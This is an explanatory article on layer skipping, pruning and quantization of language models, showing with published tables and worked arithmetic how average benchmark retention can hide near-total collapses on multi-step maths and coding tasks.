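# How average benchmark scores hide the collapse of chain-of-thought reasoning in layer-skipped and compressed language models

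## Layer skipping, compression and the two ways of scoring a model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it runs a stack of several dozen layers for each token. This takes a lot of computation, so engineers look for ways to reduce it in a finished model. They can bypass some layers while the model runs (layer skipping) or shrink the model itself (compression). To check the result, they usually run a set of benchmarks and report an average score. The average can look acceptable even when the model has almost lost the ability to do chain-of-thought reasoning, which means solving a problem by writing out intermediate steps before the final answer.

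*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) reports the effect of using the LayerSkip method to skip the last 8 of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.673 to 0.650, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model works out in writing, fell from 0.679 to 0.0.

### What a layer adds

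Inside the model each token has a running representation, a vector of a few thousand numbers. Layer number l takes this vector, h_l, and adds an update to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

F_l covers both parts of the layer. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output head turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

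Skipping layer l means leaving out its update, F_l(h_l), so that h_(l+1) = h_l. The next layer still receives a vector of the usual size, so the model still runs and produces text. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that skipping a layer discards only that layer's update, which tends to be small.

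Skipping a layer also causes an indirect loss. The vector that reaches the output head is h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + …, with one F term per layer. Removing the term for layer 10 changes h_11, h_12 and all later inputs, which changes every later term. The later layers may dampen or amplify these changes. In ordinary training, they only received inputs that contained the missing term.

### Skipping, pruning and quantization

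Static skipping bypasses the same layers for every token and every task. Goel and colleagues, for instance, choose in advance which layers to skip and never skip two adjacent ones.

Early exit runs the first E layers and then sends the vector straight to the output head. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built *LayerSkip*, the method in the opening example, on this idea. On one coding prompt, they found that Llama 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers per token to arrive at its final prediction, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about 26% of the computation. An ordinary output head also isn't trained on vectors from the middle layers. LayerSkip therefore adds training that drops later layers at random and applies the training loss at every depth.

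In the complete method, the early layers draft a few tokens, the remaining layers check them, and the model replaces any draft that fails. This is a form of speculative decoding, and it means all 32 layers contribute to the answer. Luo and colleagues switched the check off to compare methods at equal depth, so the 0.0 on GSM8K is the score of the shortened model alone.

Dynamic skipping lets the choice of layers depend on the token or the input. In FlexiDepth, Luo and colleagues' method, each of the last 16 layers has a router, a small network that computes a score between 0 and 1 from the token's vector. If the score exceeds a threshold, the token goes through the layer. Otherwise it goes through an adapter, a much smaller network that aligns its vector with those of tokens that went through the layer. The layer still computes the attention data (the "keys" and "values") of tokens that skip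 it, because later tokens could not otherwise attend to them. The average number of layers used per token varied with the task, from 21.95 for copying a paragraph to 28.65 for summarizing it and 30.27 for continuing it. FlexiDepth does not yet make the model faster in practice, because hardware handles the irregular skipping patterns inefficiently.

Layer pruning permanently removes whole layers. Deleting a fixed set of layers produces the same computation, and so the same scores, as always skipping them, but deletion also frees memory. Pruning and skipping methods can therefore appear in the same table. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple alternatives to picking layers by a score. Reverse-order pruning works backwards from the second-to-last layer and keeps the last one because the output depends heavily on it. LaCo merges a layer with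 the layers after it by adding the differences between their weights and its own to the earlier layer, then dropping the later ones.

Weight pruning keeps every layer but sets individual weights, or small groups of them, to zero. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Elhoushi and colleagues note that weight pruning and quantization need specialized hardware or software to speed a model up, while running fewer layers does not.

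### How researchers choose the layers

Most methods look for layers that change their input very little. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned it into a score that they call Block Influence:

BI_l = 1 − average of cos(h_l, h_(l+1))

The average runs over all tokens of a calibration text, which needs no questions or answers; Men and colleagues used PG19, a collection of books. They run the model on this text, record the vectors before and after every layer, and delete the layers with the lowest scores. One pass scores every layer, whereas dropping each layer in turn and measuring the damage would take one pass per layer and one more for the intact model. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), which tests such scores on robot-control models, describes Block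 Influence as a widely adopted baseline.

Low scores tend to occur in the middle and later layers. Men and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In the common "pre-norm" design, the running vector grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each update stays about the same size, so a late update changes the vector's direction less than an early one. Their derivation covers only models with random starting weights, though they observed the same high similarity in trained models. It also suggests caution in interpreting low scores, since a late layer can score low simply because the vector it adds to is already long.

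Block Influence measures the size of a change, but a small change can matter a lot. Suppose a vector is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity between (10, 0) and (10, 1) is 0.995, so the layer scores 0.005 and appears safe to remove. But if a later layer picks the answer from the second number alone, removing this layer deletes the information needed to pick it.

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, there is a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong once its lowest-scoring layer is removed, and that layer's score can be as low as one likes. The layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify. The proof shows only that such a model is possible, so they also removed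 single layers from three real models and tested each on ten datasets. In OLMo, an open research model, layer 16 has a very low score, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. The strength of the correlation between a layer's score and the damage from removing it was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important, and including them might have made the score look somewhat better.

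The damage also depended on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of maths problems, but by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, so no single ranking of layers can be right for both.

Hinostroza and colleagues propose ranking layers by how much accuracy drops when each one is removed. The method works better when the calibration data resemble the eventual tasks. After they removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B this way, the model averaged 65.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 60.1 when they ranked layers by cosine similarity. However, their method averaged only 50.2 when they calibrated it on C4, a collection of web text. It is also slow, taking 4.6 hours on average, compared with under 9 minutes for cosine similarity.

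Cosine similarity also depends on the calibration text. Wang and colleagues computed Block Influence for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with different texts. The first layers to be removed would be 20, 17 and 21 with PG19, a collection of books, but 2, 3 and 1 with problems from a maths benchmark. The order hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites further evidence, from Llama and Qwen models, that which layers look redundant changes with the calibration objective. A layer can therefore be called redundant only for a particular body of text, and books contain little worked arithmetic.

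### Likelihood scoring and generation scoring

The benchmarks differ in subject and in what they require the model to do. A multiple-choice benchmark might include the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? A. oxygen, B. carbon dioxide, C. nitrogen, D. helium." Under likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluation program feeds in the question and the options, then reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. If these are 0.21 for A, 0.38 for B, 0.17 for C and 0.09 for D, the program marks the model correct because B, the right answer, has the highest probability. The remaining 0.15, spread over the rest of the vocabulary, doesn't affect the score.

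Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the formal version. They maintain lm-eval, a program that many of the studies in this field use for testing. For an answer y made up of several tokens, the program adds up the log-probability of each token given the question x and the tokens before it:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(y_i | x, y_0, …, y_(i−1))

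The chosen answer is the one with the highest sum of log-probabilities. Because log-probabilities are never positive, long answers tend to get lower sums, so evaluators often divide by the length of the answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic and Islamic culture, avoids the problem by scoring only the answer's letter. Either way, likelihood scoring allows no chain of thought before the answer, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) observes.

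Under generation scoring, the model writes out its answer to a problem such as "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" It produces one token at a time, and the program appends each token to the input before the model produces the next, until a stopping condition is met. The model might write "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26. The answer is 26." The program extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer. It does not grade the steps, but the model has to get through them, and each new token depends on what the model has already written.

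The same questions can be scored either way, depending on the test set-up, so readers cannot tell what a score measures from the benchmark's name alone. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) runs the same benchmarks in free-text and multiple-choice versions. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses likelihoods for open models and generated text for closed ones, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

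### The benchmarks

Ten benchmarks recur in the research on skipped and compressed models. The last column gives the usual scoring.

| Benchmark | What it contains | How evaluators score it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | Likelihood of the answer letter |
| HellaSwag | Short everyday scenes, each with four possible endings | Likelihood of each ending, adjusted for length |
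| WinoGrande | Sentences with a gap that one of two names or nouns fills | Likelihood of the two completed versions |
| CoQA | A conversation of questions about a passage | Generation; word overlap with a reference answer (F1) |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | Generation; exact match of the final number |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition-level maths problems | Generation; match of the final answer |
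| AIME | Problems from a US invitational maths exam, 30 a year | Generation; match of the final answer |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 kinds of task that earlier models found difficult, many needing several steps of logic | Generation, usually with a chain of thought; exact match |
| HumanEval | Python functions to complete from a description | Generation; the code must pass tests |
| MBPP | Short, basic Python tasks | Generation; the code must pass tests |

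The two programming benchmarks are usually scored by pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt. On MATH-500 and AIME, Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers, so that odd formatting would not count as an error. A single AIME exam has so few problems that each is worth more than three percentage points. CoQA results in older tables need careful reading, because Men and colleagues cite the CoQA paper but expand the abbreviation as CommonSenseQA, which is a different test.

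### Retention

To compare losses across benchmarks, researchers calculate retention, which is the changed model's score on a task divided by the original model's score on the same task. In the opening example, retention is 0.650 / 0.673, or 97%, on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. Average retention is the mean over all the tasks in a suite.

Retention is a useful measure only when the original model scores reasonably well. Goel and colleagues warn about tasks on which it scores 10% or less, because a rise from 2% to 4% would count as 200% retention and might be pure chance. Retention figures slightly over 100% are common and often mean little.

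Both scores also have to come from the same set-up. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using two common prompt styles. The model scored 50.1% with one and 72.4% with the other. Dividing a score from one style by a score from the other would make an unchanged model appear much worse or much better.

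## Task-by-task results when layers are skipped during inference

The opening example, in which a model kept its MMLU score but lost its entire GSM8K score, comes from a larger table. Luo and colleagues applied five methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using each once to drop 4 of the 32 layers and once to drop 8, and ran every version on the same six benchmarks. The model only has to rank listed answers on MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but has to write its own on GSM8K, HumanEval and CoQA.

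| Method | Layers dropped | Average retention | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K | HumanEval | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 100% | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.679 | 0.299 | 0.784 |
| LayerSkip | 4 | 54.0% | 0.659 | 0.636 | 0.676 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.350 |
| ShortGPT | 4 | 69.1% | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.700 | 0.536 | 0.092 | 0.145 |
| LaCo | 4 | 81.7% | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.724 | 0.581 | 0.031 | 0.778 |
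| MindSkip | 4 | 84.2% | 0.664 | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.378 | 0.189 | 0.720 |
| FlexiDepth | 4 | 106.5% | 0.663 | 0.724 | 0.756 | 0.695 | 0.390 | 0.810 |
| LayerSkip | 8 | 43.9% | 0.650 | 0.525 | 0.640 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.049 |
| ShortGPT | 8 | 32.0% | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.597 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.005 |
| LaCo | 8 | 65.3% | 0.656 | 0.628 | 0.695 | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| MindSkip | 8 | 60.2% | 0.602 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.620 |
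| FlexiDepth | 8 | 100.7% | 0.616 | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.341 | 0.801 |

With 4 fewer layers, LaCo retained an average of 81.7% of the original model's scores, but the losses were uneven. It kept at least 85% of the original score on five benchmarks and only 10% on HumanEval, where the score fell from 0.299 to 0.031. That means it solved 5 of the 164 problems, down from 49.

With 8 layers skipped, MindSkip retained an average of 60.2% of the original score across six benchmarks, but no individual result was close to 60%. It retained between 87% and 92% on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and 79% on CoQA, while its score fell from 0.679 to 0.039 on GSM8K and from 0.299 to 0.024 on HumanEval.

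Two models with similar averages can also have quite different abilities. At 4 layers, MindSkip (84.2%) and LaCo (81.7%) look almost interchangeable. But LaCo kept 86% of its GSM8K score and 10% of its HumanEval score, while MindSkip kept 56% and 63%. Someone who needs maths and someone who needs code should choose differently, and the averages don't help either of them. (One average also looks like a slip. The six scores for LaCo at 8 layers give 63.6%, not the printed 65.3%.)

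CoQA also requires the model to write its answers, but LaCo and MindSkip kept most of their CoQA scores at 8 layers, so having to write text does not by itself cause a collapse. CoQA answers are short, and Luo and colleagues link the near-zero scores on GSM8K and HumanEval to the longer reasoning those benchmarks need.

### What the five methods do

Luo and colleagues call all five "layer-skipping methods", but ShortGPT permanently deletes layers and LaCo permanently merges them. They describe applying LayerSkip, the early-exit method, to the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and don't mention the special training it normally relies on. If the model lacked that training, that may be why its GSM8K score fell to 0.004 with only 4 layers skipped.

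Only MindSkip and FlexiDepth choose which layers to skip dynamically, and Luo and colleagues trained both on the same instruction data. MindSkip's developers had found that skipping whole layers does serious damage and recommended skipping only the attention part. Luo and colleagues skipped whole layers anyway so that all the methods would drop the same number of layers. The table is therefore good evidence of how skipping whole layers affects each task, but it doesn't show how the methods rank at their best.

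### How FlexiDepth keeps its GSM8K score

FlexiDepth is the exception in the table, with 0.662 on GSM8K after skipping 8 layers. The router's score g, besides deciding whether a token skips a layer, also sets the size of the token's update. If the token goes through the layer, the model multiplies the feed-forward output by g. If the token skips the layer, its vector x becomes

x' = x + (1 − g) · Adapter(Norm(x))

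where Norm rescales the vector and the adapter is a feed-forward network with one-sixteenth of the usual inner width. The original weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only the routers and adapters, and minimizes

loss = next-token loss + α · average over tokens of (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_L)²

The second term penalizes each token for the layers it uses. Squaring the sum makes the penalty rise faster as a token uses more layers, which keeps the model from learning to skip every layer or none. A larger α produces more skipping.

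Luo and colleagues then weakened the parts one at a time. They started from a single model with α = 0.001, which scored 0.657 on GSM8K and had an average retention of 102.1%.

- With a simpler, linear router, GSM8K fell to 0.131 and HumanEval to 0.055, while MMLU stayed at 0.619. The average was 68.7%. Luo and colleagues found that this router gave too few layers to tokens that needed difficult computation.
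- Without the keys and values of skipped tokens, GSM8K fell to 0.366, but HellaSwag and WinoGrande barely moved. The average was 84.3%.
- Without the adapter, everything failed, including MMLU at 0.226. The average was 28.1%.

The first two changes to FlexiDepth cause the same kind of uneven damage as the other methods, and so does a heavier skipping penalty. With α = 0.002, the average was still 86.6% and no multiple-choice benchmark lost more than about 5%, but GSM8K fell to 0.528 and HumanEval fell to 0.140, less than half its original score.

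The trained router seems to use more layers when a task requires calculation. When Luo and colleagues gave the model lists of numbers, it used an average of 20.09 layers per token to repeat a list, 22.45 to add the numbers and 23.90 to multiply them.

No single model achieved the 100.7% average. Luo and colleagues trained several versions with different values of α and, for each benchmark, reported the version that skipped about 8 layers on that benchmark. The version with α = 0.001 skipped 10.4 layers on GSM8K but only 4.1 on MMLU and 2.0 on HellaSwag. The average also combines 92% retention on MMLU with 114% on HumanEval, where the gain came from solving seven more problems.

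Luo and colleagues considered whether FlexiDepth's gains came simply from its training data. Llama 3 with all its weights fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.554 on GSM8K and 0.354 on HumanEval, both lower than FlexiDepth's scores with 4 layers skipped. They suggest that skipping may act as a form of regularization, keeping the model from relying on noisy detail, but leave this for future work. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because full fine-tuning changes weights that FlexiDepth leaves alone.

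The method also worked on two other models. Llama-2-13B skipped an average of 6.4 layers with 100.2% average retention. Qwen2.5-3B reached 101.5%, but it skipped only about 1.5 layers, so there was little damage for the method to avoid.

### The released FlexiDepth model on a harder test

Luo and colleagues published one trained FlexiDepth model. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026), which introduces software that lets a standard serving system benefit from token-by-token skipping, also compares this model with the original on three benchmarks. The FlexiDepth model scored 0.68 points higher on CoQA, 3.26 points lower on GSM8K and 8.39 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, where it wrote out a chain of thought.

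The original model scores about 68% on BIG-Bench Hard, so the published model lost roughly an eighth of its score. This is a clear loss on a reasoning test, though far from a collapse. The method's reported average of 100.7% does not reflect this loss because Luo and colleagues' suite did not include BIG-Bench Hard.

The two results come from different set-ups, so the point changes can't simply be added to Luo and colleagues' table. Da and colleagues put the GSM8K questions in a chat format, and the original model scored about 78% rather than 67.9%. They also tested one fixed model, not a different version for each benchmark.

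Even the direction of the GSM8K change depended on how the grading program found the answer. lm-eval's strict filter accepts a number only after a particular marker, while its flexible filter takes the last number in the text. FlexiDepth gained 5.31 points under the strict filter and lost 5.53 under the flexible one. The strict filter failed to extract 20.5% of the original model's answers, for example when a dollar sign preceded the number. The flexible filter misread 2.9% of the FlexiDepth model's answers, because that model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" and the filter took 95 as the answer. The −3.26 figure comes from using the strict filter where it works and the flexible one elsewhere, which seems the most sensible of the three methods.

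The FlexiDepth model also wrote longer answers, which accuracy scores don't measure. Da and colleagues gave both models 3,600 maths prompts under heavy load and let them stop on their own, up to a length limit. The original averaged 116 tokens per answer and the FlexiDepth model 330. The FlexiDepth model reached the limit on 99 prompts, compared with 3 for the original. When they ran both models outside the serving software on 500 of these prompts, the FlexiDepth model got stuck repeating its answer line on 11 and the original on none. A repeated answer can still be correct, so the repetition may not lower the accuracy score. But writing nearly three times as much cancels the computation saved by skipping a quarter of the layers.

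Da and colleagues also trained skippers of the same design for two newer Alibaba models. Qwen3-4B lost 2.65 points on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B lost between 3.26 and 10.01 points across three versions of its skipper, with the largest loss in the version that skipped the most layers. Da and colleagues present these skippers as proofs of concept and used only the first of FlexiDepth's two training stages, so full training might reduce the losses.

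### Answer quality in other dynamic skippers

Users can't choose how much FlexiDepth skips. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, built a layer-skipping method that takes a budget with each request. A budget of 0.6 sets a target of running 60% of the model's layers per token on average, though individual tokens can use more or fewer. The prompt always goes through every layer, and skipping begins only when the model starts generating its response.

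At a budget of 0.4, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell to nearly zero under every method tested. The reference model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.428, while AVERT scored 0.020 and the five competing set-ups scored between 0 and 0.016. The drop is not surprising, because the skipping was much heavier than in Luo and colleagues' table, but it shows that processing the prompt at full depth is not enough to protect the reasoning that follows.

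A budget of 0.7 is more informative because the answers still scored well on other measures. AVERT's GSM8K score, averaged over five training runs, fell by about half, from 0.424 at full budget to 0.218. But its answers to general instructions kept 93% of their score from Prometheus-2, a language model that grades answers from 1 to 5.

Zheng and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-3B. At a budget of 0.4, its scores fell less than the Llama model's, but they still fell far more on maths than on anything else. In the table, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure word overlap with a reference answer. IFEval checks whether an answer follows instructions that a program can verify, and PIQA is a two-option test of physical common sense.

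| Measure | Reference model | AVERT, budget 0.4 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (1 to 5) | 3.460 | 3.133 | 91% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.294 | 0.287 | 98% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 90% |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 0.268 | 0.272 | 101% |
| IFEval, single instructions | 0.399 | 0.383 | 96% |
| PIQA | 0.755 | 0.712 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 0.575 | 0.212 | 37% |

The seven retentions average 87%. Six of these measures would suggest a lightly damaged model, and five of those six grade text that the model wrote itself. So a suite can contain plenty of generated text and still miss the loss if none of it requires several steps of reasoning. (The PIQA score comes from a separately trained version that also skips layers in the prompt.)

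Word overlap is a particularly poor check on text written by a layer-skipping model. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt BUDDY, another layer-skipping model that takes a budget, from its published description. When asked for two synonyms, it gave "enraged" twice and still scored 0.900 on ROUGE-L. They also trained their own FlexiDepth model with a light skipping penalty, so it ran 89% of its layers. When asked how to wrap a present, it repeated the steps for cutting and taping the paper. A recipe answer named the dish and then kept repeating an unrelated phrase about time.

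That FlexiDepth model scored 0.260 on ROUGE-L, only slightly below AVERT's 0.274 at a similar depth, but its Prometheus-2 score was 2.54, compared with 3.60 for AVERT. Some of this gap may be unrelated to skipping, because AVERT's training also adjusts the underlying model to the style of the test instructions, while FlexiDepth leaves that model frozen.

Some work on dynamic skipping doesn't report graded answers. In *LayerRoute*, Sikdar (2026) trained a skipper for Qwen2.5-0.5B ten times and found a consistent speed-up averaging 4%. Sikdar measured quality by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text. Perplexity improved in all ten runs, but the baseline was the same fine-tuned model running all its layers, not the original model. The result also doesn't show whether the model can still solve a problem in writing, because a model predicting existing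 text never has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Skipping the same layers for every token

Goel and colleagues tested static skipping on four benchmarks that all require written answers. Their rule for choosing which layers to skip needs no training. They rank the layers by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, then choose from the most similar down until they have enough, passing over any layer next to one already chosen.

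The experiment tested whether the way a model learns to write affects how much layer skipping it can tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an autoregressive model, which writes from left to right. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts with a blank answer and fills it in over several passes through the whole text. Dream-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. The table gives retention on each benchmark.

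| Model | Layers skipped | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 82% | 88% | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 42% | 37% | 45% | 47% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Dream-7B-base | 2 | 101% | 69% | 95% | 48% | 78% |
| Dream-7B-base | 4 | 68% | 50% | 61% | 80% | 65% |
| Dream-7B-base | 6 | 22% | 25% | 8% | 14% | 17% |
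| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 2 | 95% | 108% | 96% | 107% | 102% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 4 | 94% | 87% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 6 | 94% | 97% | 83% | 93% | 92% |

Qwen went from a moderate loss to almost nothing within four more layers. Its averages describe it fairly well, because the four benchmarks fell together and the suite contains no multiple-choice scores to hold the average up. (The paper's introduction gives about 63% for autoregressive models at 2 skipped layers. The scores in its table work out to 85%, which is also the figure in its results section.)

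With 2 layers skipped, Dream-7B-base retained 78% of its score on average, but that average combines 101% on GSM8K with 48% on MBPP, where the score fell from 0.44 to 0.21. This doesn't look like a general loss of programming ability, since the model kept 95% on HumanEval, the other Python benchmark. With 3 layers skipped, MBPP retention was 91%. Under the published rule, a larger skip set contains the smaller one, so skipping one more layer apparently restored most of the score. Chance, answer formatting or an interaction between the skipped layers could each be responsible, but in any case a method shouldn't be judged at a single skip count.

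Three things complicate the large contrast between Qwen and LLaDA. Skipping six layers removes 21% of Qwen's 28 layers but 19% of LLaDA's 32. Qwen's original GSM8K score of 0.62 is also suspiciously low, given that the instruction-tuned version of Dream, which descends from Qwen2.5, scored 0.80. If the set-up kept Qwen from showing its full ability, its GSM8K retentions are hard to interpret precisely, although a fall to 0.04 is still a collapse. Finally, LLaDA is the only model in the study trained by diffusion from the start, so other differences between the models could explain some of its tolerance to layer skipping.

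With 8 layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score but only 60% of its HumanEval score. When Goel and colleagues allowed adjacent layers to be skipped, these figures fell to 40% and 8%. With 6 layers skipped, adding another speed-up that reuses computation between passes reduced GSM8K retention from 94% to 68%. Testing layer skipping alone may therefore overestimate the performance of a system that combines several shortcuts.

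### Early exit in newer models

Early exit has lost most of its promise for recent models, at least without extra training. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the most layers it could skip. For each token, they compared each layer's scores for possible next tokens with the last layer's scores, and stopped at the first layer where the two were similar enough. A real system could not do this, because it would have to run the last layer before deciding whether to skip it. Wei and colleagues then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than 5 points.

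| Model | MMLU, full depth and early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K, full depth and early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.41, 0.38 | 4.69% | 0.21, 0.17 | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.18% | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.32% | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.00% | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.10% | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.62% |
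| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74, 0.69 | 7.26% | 0.61, 0.57 | 4.48% |

On GSM8K, Llama3-8B skips about one layer for every 80 tokens. Four of the six models could skip less on GSM8K than on MMLU, while Qwen3-8B could skip more. The allowed drop of 5 points is also a larger share of a low score than of a high one. Llama2-7B's GSM8K score fell from 0.21 to 0.17, a loss of about a fifth that is still within the allowance.

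The tests used only 100 prompts per benchmark, and Qwen2-7B's 0.24 on MMLU is no better than guessing even with no layers skipped. The decline is also uneven, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could skip more than Llama2-7B. Wei and colleagues also developed a score for how well a model suits early exit, based on how soon its middle layers resemble the last one. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones of the same family. Instruction tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score. Published snapshots of Pythia-12B show its middle layers growing less like the last layer as training went on. Wei and colleagues focus on methods that need little or no extra training, but they note that earlier work improved early exit by fine-tuning the model or adding output heads to its middle layers. They plan to include such tuning in their benchmark.

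## How averaging turns a collapse into a modest loss

When Luo and colleagues used LaCo to cut 4 layers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model kept only 10% of its HumanEval score, yet its average retention was 81.7%. Averaging causes this gap and would do so in any suite with several tasks.

### The dilution rule

For K equally weighted tasks with retentions r_1 to r_K, average retention is

R = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K) / K

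If one task falls to a retention of r and all the others stay at 100%, this becomes

R = 1 − (1 − r)/K

When an average covers K tasks, a task that falls to zero lowers it by only 1/K. The average is still 83.3% with six tasks, 90% with ten and 95% with twenty. Adding tasks that the compression doesn't affect raises the average without improving the model.

At 4 layers, LaCo's retention is 99.7% on MMLU, 98.2% on HellaSwag, 97.3% on WinoGrande, 85.6% on GSM8K, 10.4% on HumanEval and 99.2% on CoQA. The HumanEval loss lowers the six-task average by 14.9 points, and the other five losses together lower it by 3.3 points. If the model had failed every HumanEval problem, the average would have dropped only from 81.7% to 80.0%.

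The rule can also be used in reverse to find the lowest retention any single task could have, given the average. If no task improved, that minimum is K × R − (K − 1) for an average of R over K tasks, or zero if that number is negative. If the average over ten tasks is 95%, each task must therefore have retained at least 50%. If the average over six tasks is 81.7%, one task could have fallen to zero, which is possible at any average up to 83.3%.

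### Six summaries of the same results

Many well-known suites combine scores with the arithmetic mean by default, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), but there are other ways to combine them. The table applies six summaries to the results of LaCo and MindSkip, the dynamic method whose average at 4 layers is similar to LaCo's.

| Summary | LaCo | MindSkip | Question it answers |
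|---|---|---|---|
| Average retention, three multiple-choice tasks only | 98.4% | 98.2% | How well can the model still rank listed answers? |
| Median retention | 97.7% | 94.4% | How did the middle of the suite fare? |
| Ratio of mean scores | 89.5% | 86.8% | With equal use of all six tasks, how much of the total score remains? |
| Average retention | 81.7% | 84.2% | What share of its score does a task keep on average? |
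| Geometric mean of retentions | 66.2% | 82.1% | By what typical factor did the scores shrink? |
| Minimum retention | 10.4% | 55.7% | How bad is the worst loss? |

LaCo does better in the first three rows and MindSkip does better in the last three, so a defensible choice of summary could put either method first.

The 98.4% is accurate for the three tasks it covers, but it leaves out every task with a written answer. A suite of only those three tasks would make the model look almost undamaged.

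The ratio of mean scores divides the sum of LaCo's six scores, 3.478, by the original model's sum, 3.885. This is the same as averaging the retentions with each task weighted by its original score. HumanEval, where the original model scored only 0.299, gets 7.7% of the weight instead of an equal share of 16.7%. The tasks on which the original model scored lowest therefore count least, and these are often the reasoning tasks. Readers who compare two printed mean scores, here 0.648 and 0.580, are using this ratio.

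The geometric mean multiplies the six retentions together and takes the sixth root. It responds strongly to the HumanEval collapse, because keeping a tenth of one score cuts the product to a tenth. But when a score is near zero, small changes in it move the mean a lot. If LaCo had solved one HumanEval problem instead of 5, the geometric mean would have been about 50%, and if it had solved none, 0% regardless of the other five tasks. Three of the shortened models in Luo and colleagues' table solved none, so the geometric mean is zero for all three, even though LayerSkip with 4 layers skipped scored 0.659 on MMLU and ShortGPT with 8 layers removed scored only 0.307.

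This summary works better for quantities that stay well away from zero. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it to combine the energy models use on seven benchmark components, so that benchmarks with long outputs don't dominate. It uses the ordinary mean for the scores.

A collapse on any task always shows up in the minimum score, but the minimum doesn't show how the model did on the other tasks. It also tends to fall as a suite grows, because each added task could score low by chance.

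### Scores that guessing can earn

A multiple-choice score rarely falls to zero, because a model that guesses at random among four options still gets 25%. Raw retention counts those lucky guesses as ability that survived. To remove them, subtract the chance floor from both scores:

corrected retention = (score − chance) / (original score − chance)

After ShortGPT removed 8 layers, the model's MMLU score fell from 0.673 to 0.307. The model kept 46% of the original score, but guessing alone would score 0.25. Its margin over guessing was (0.307 − 0.25) / (0.673 − 0.25), or about 13%, of the original's. The effect can be even larger on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score 0.5. ShortGPT's WinoGrande score of 0.597 is 80% of the original score, but the model kept only 40% of the original's margin over guessing.

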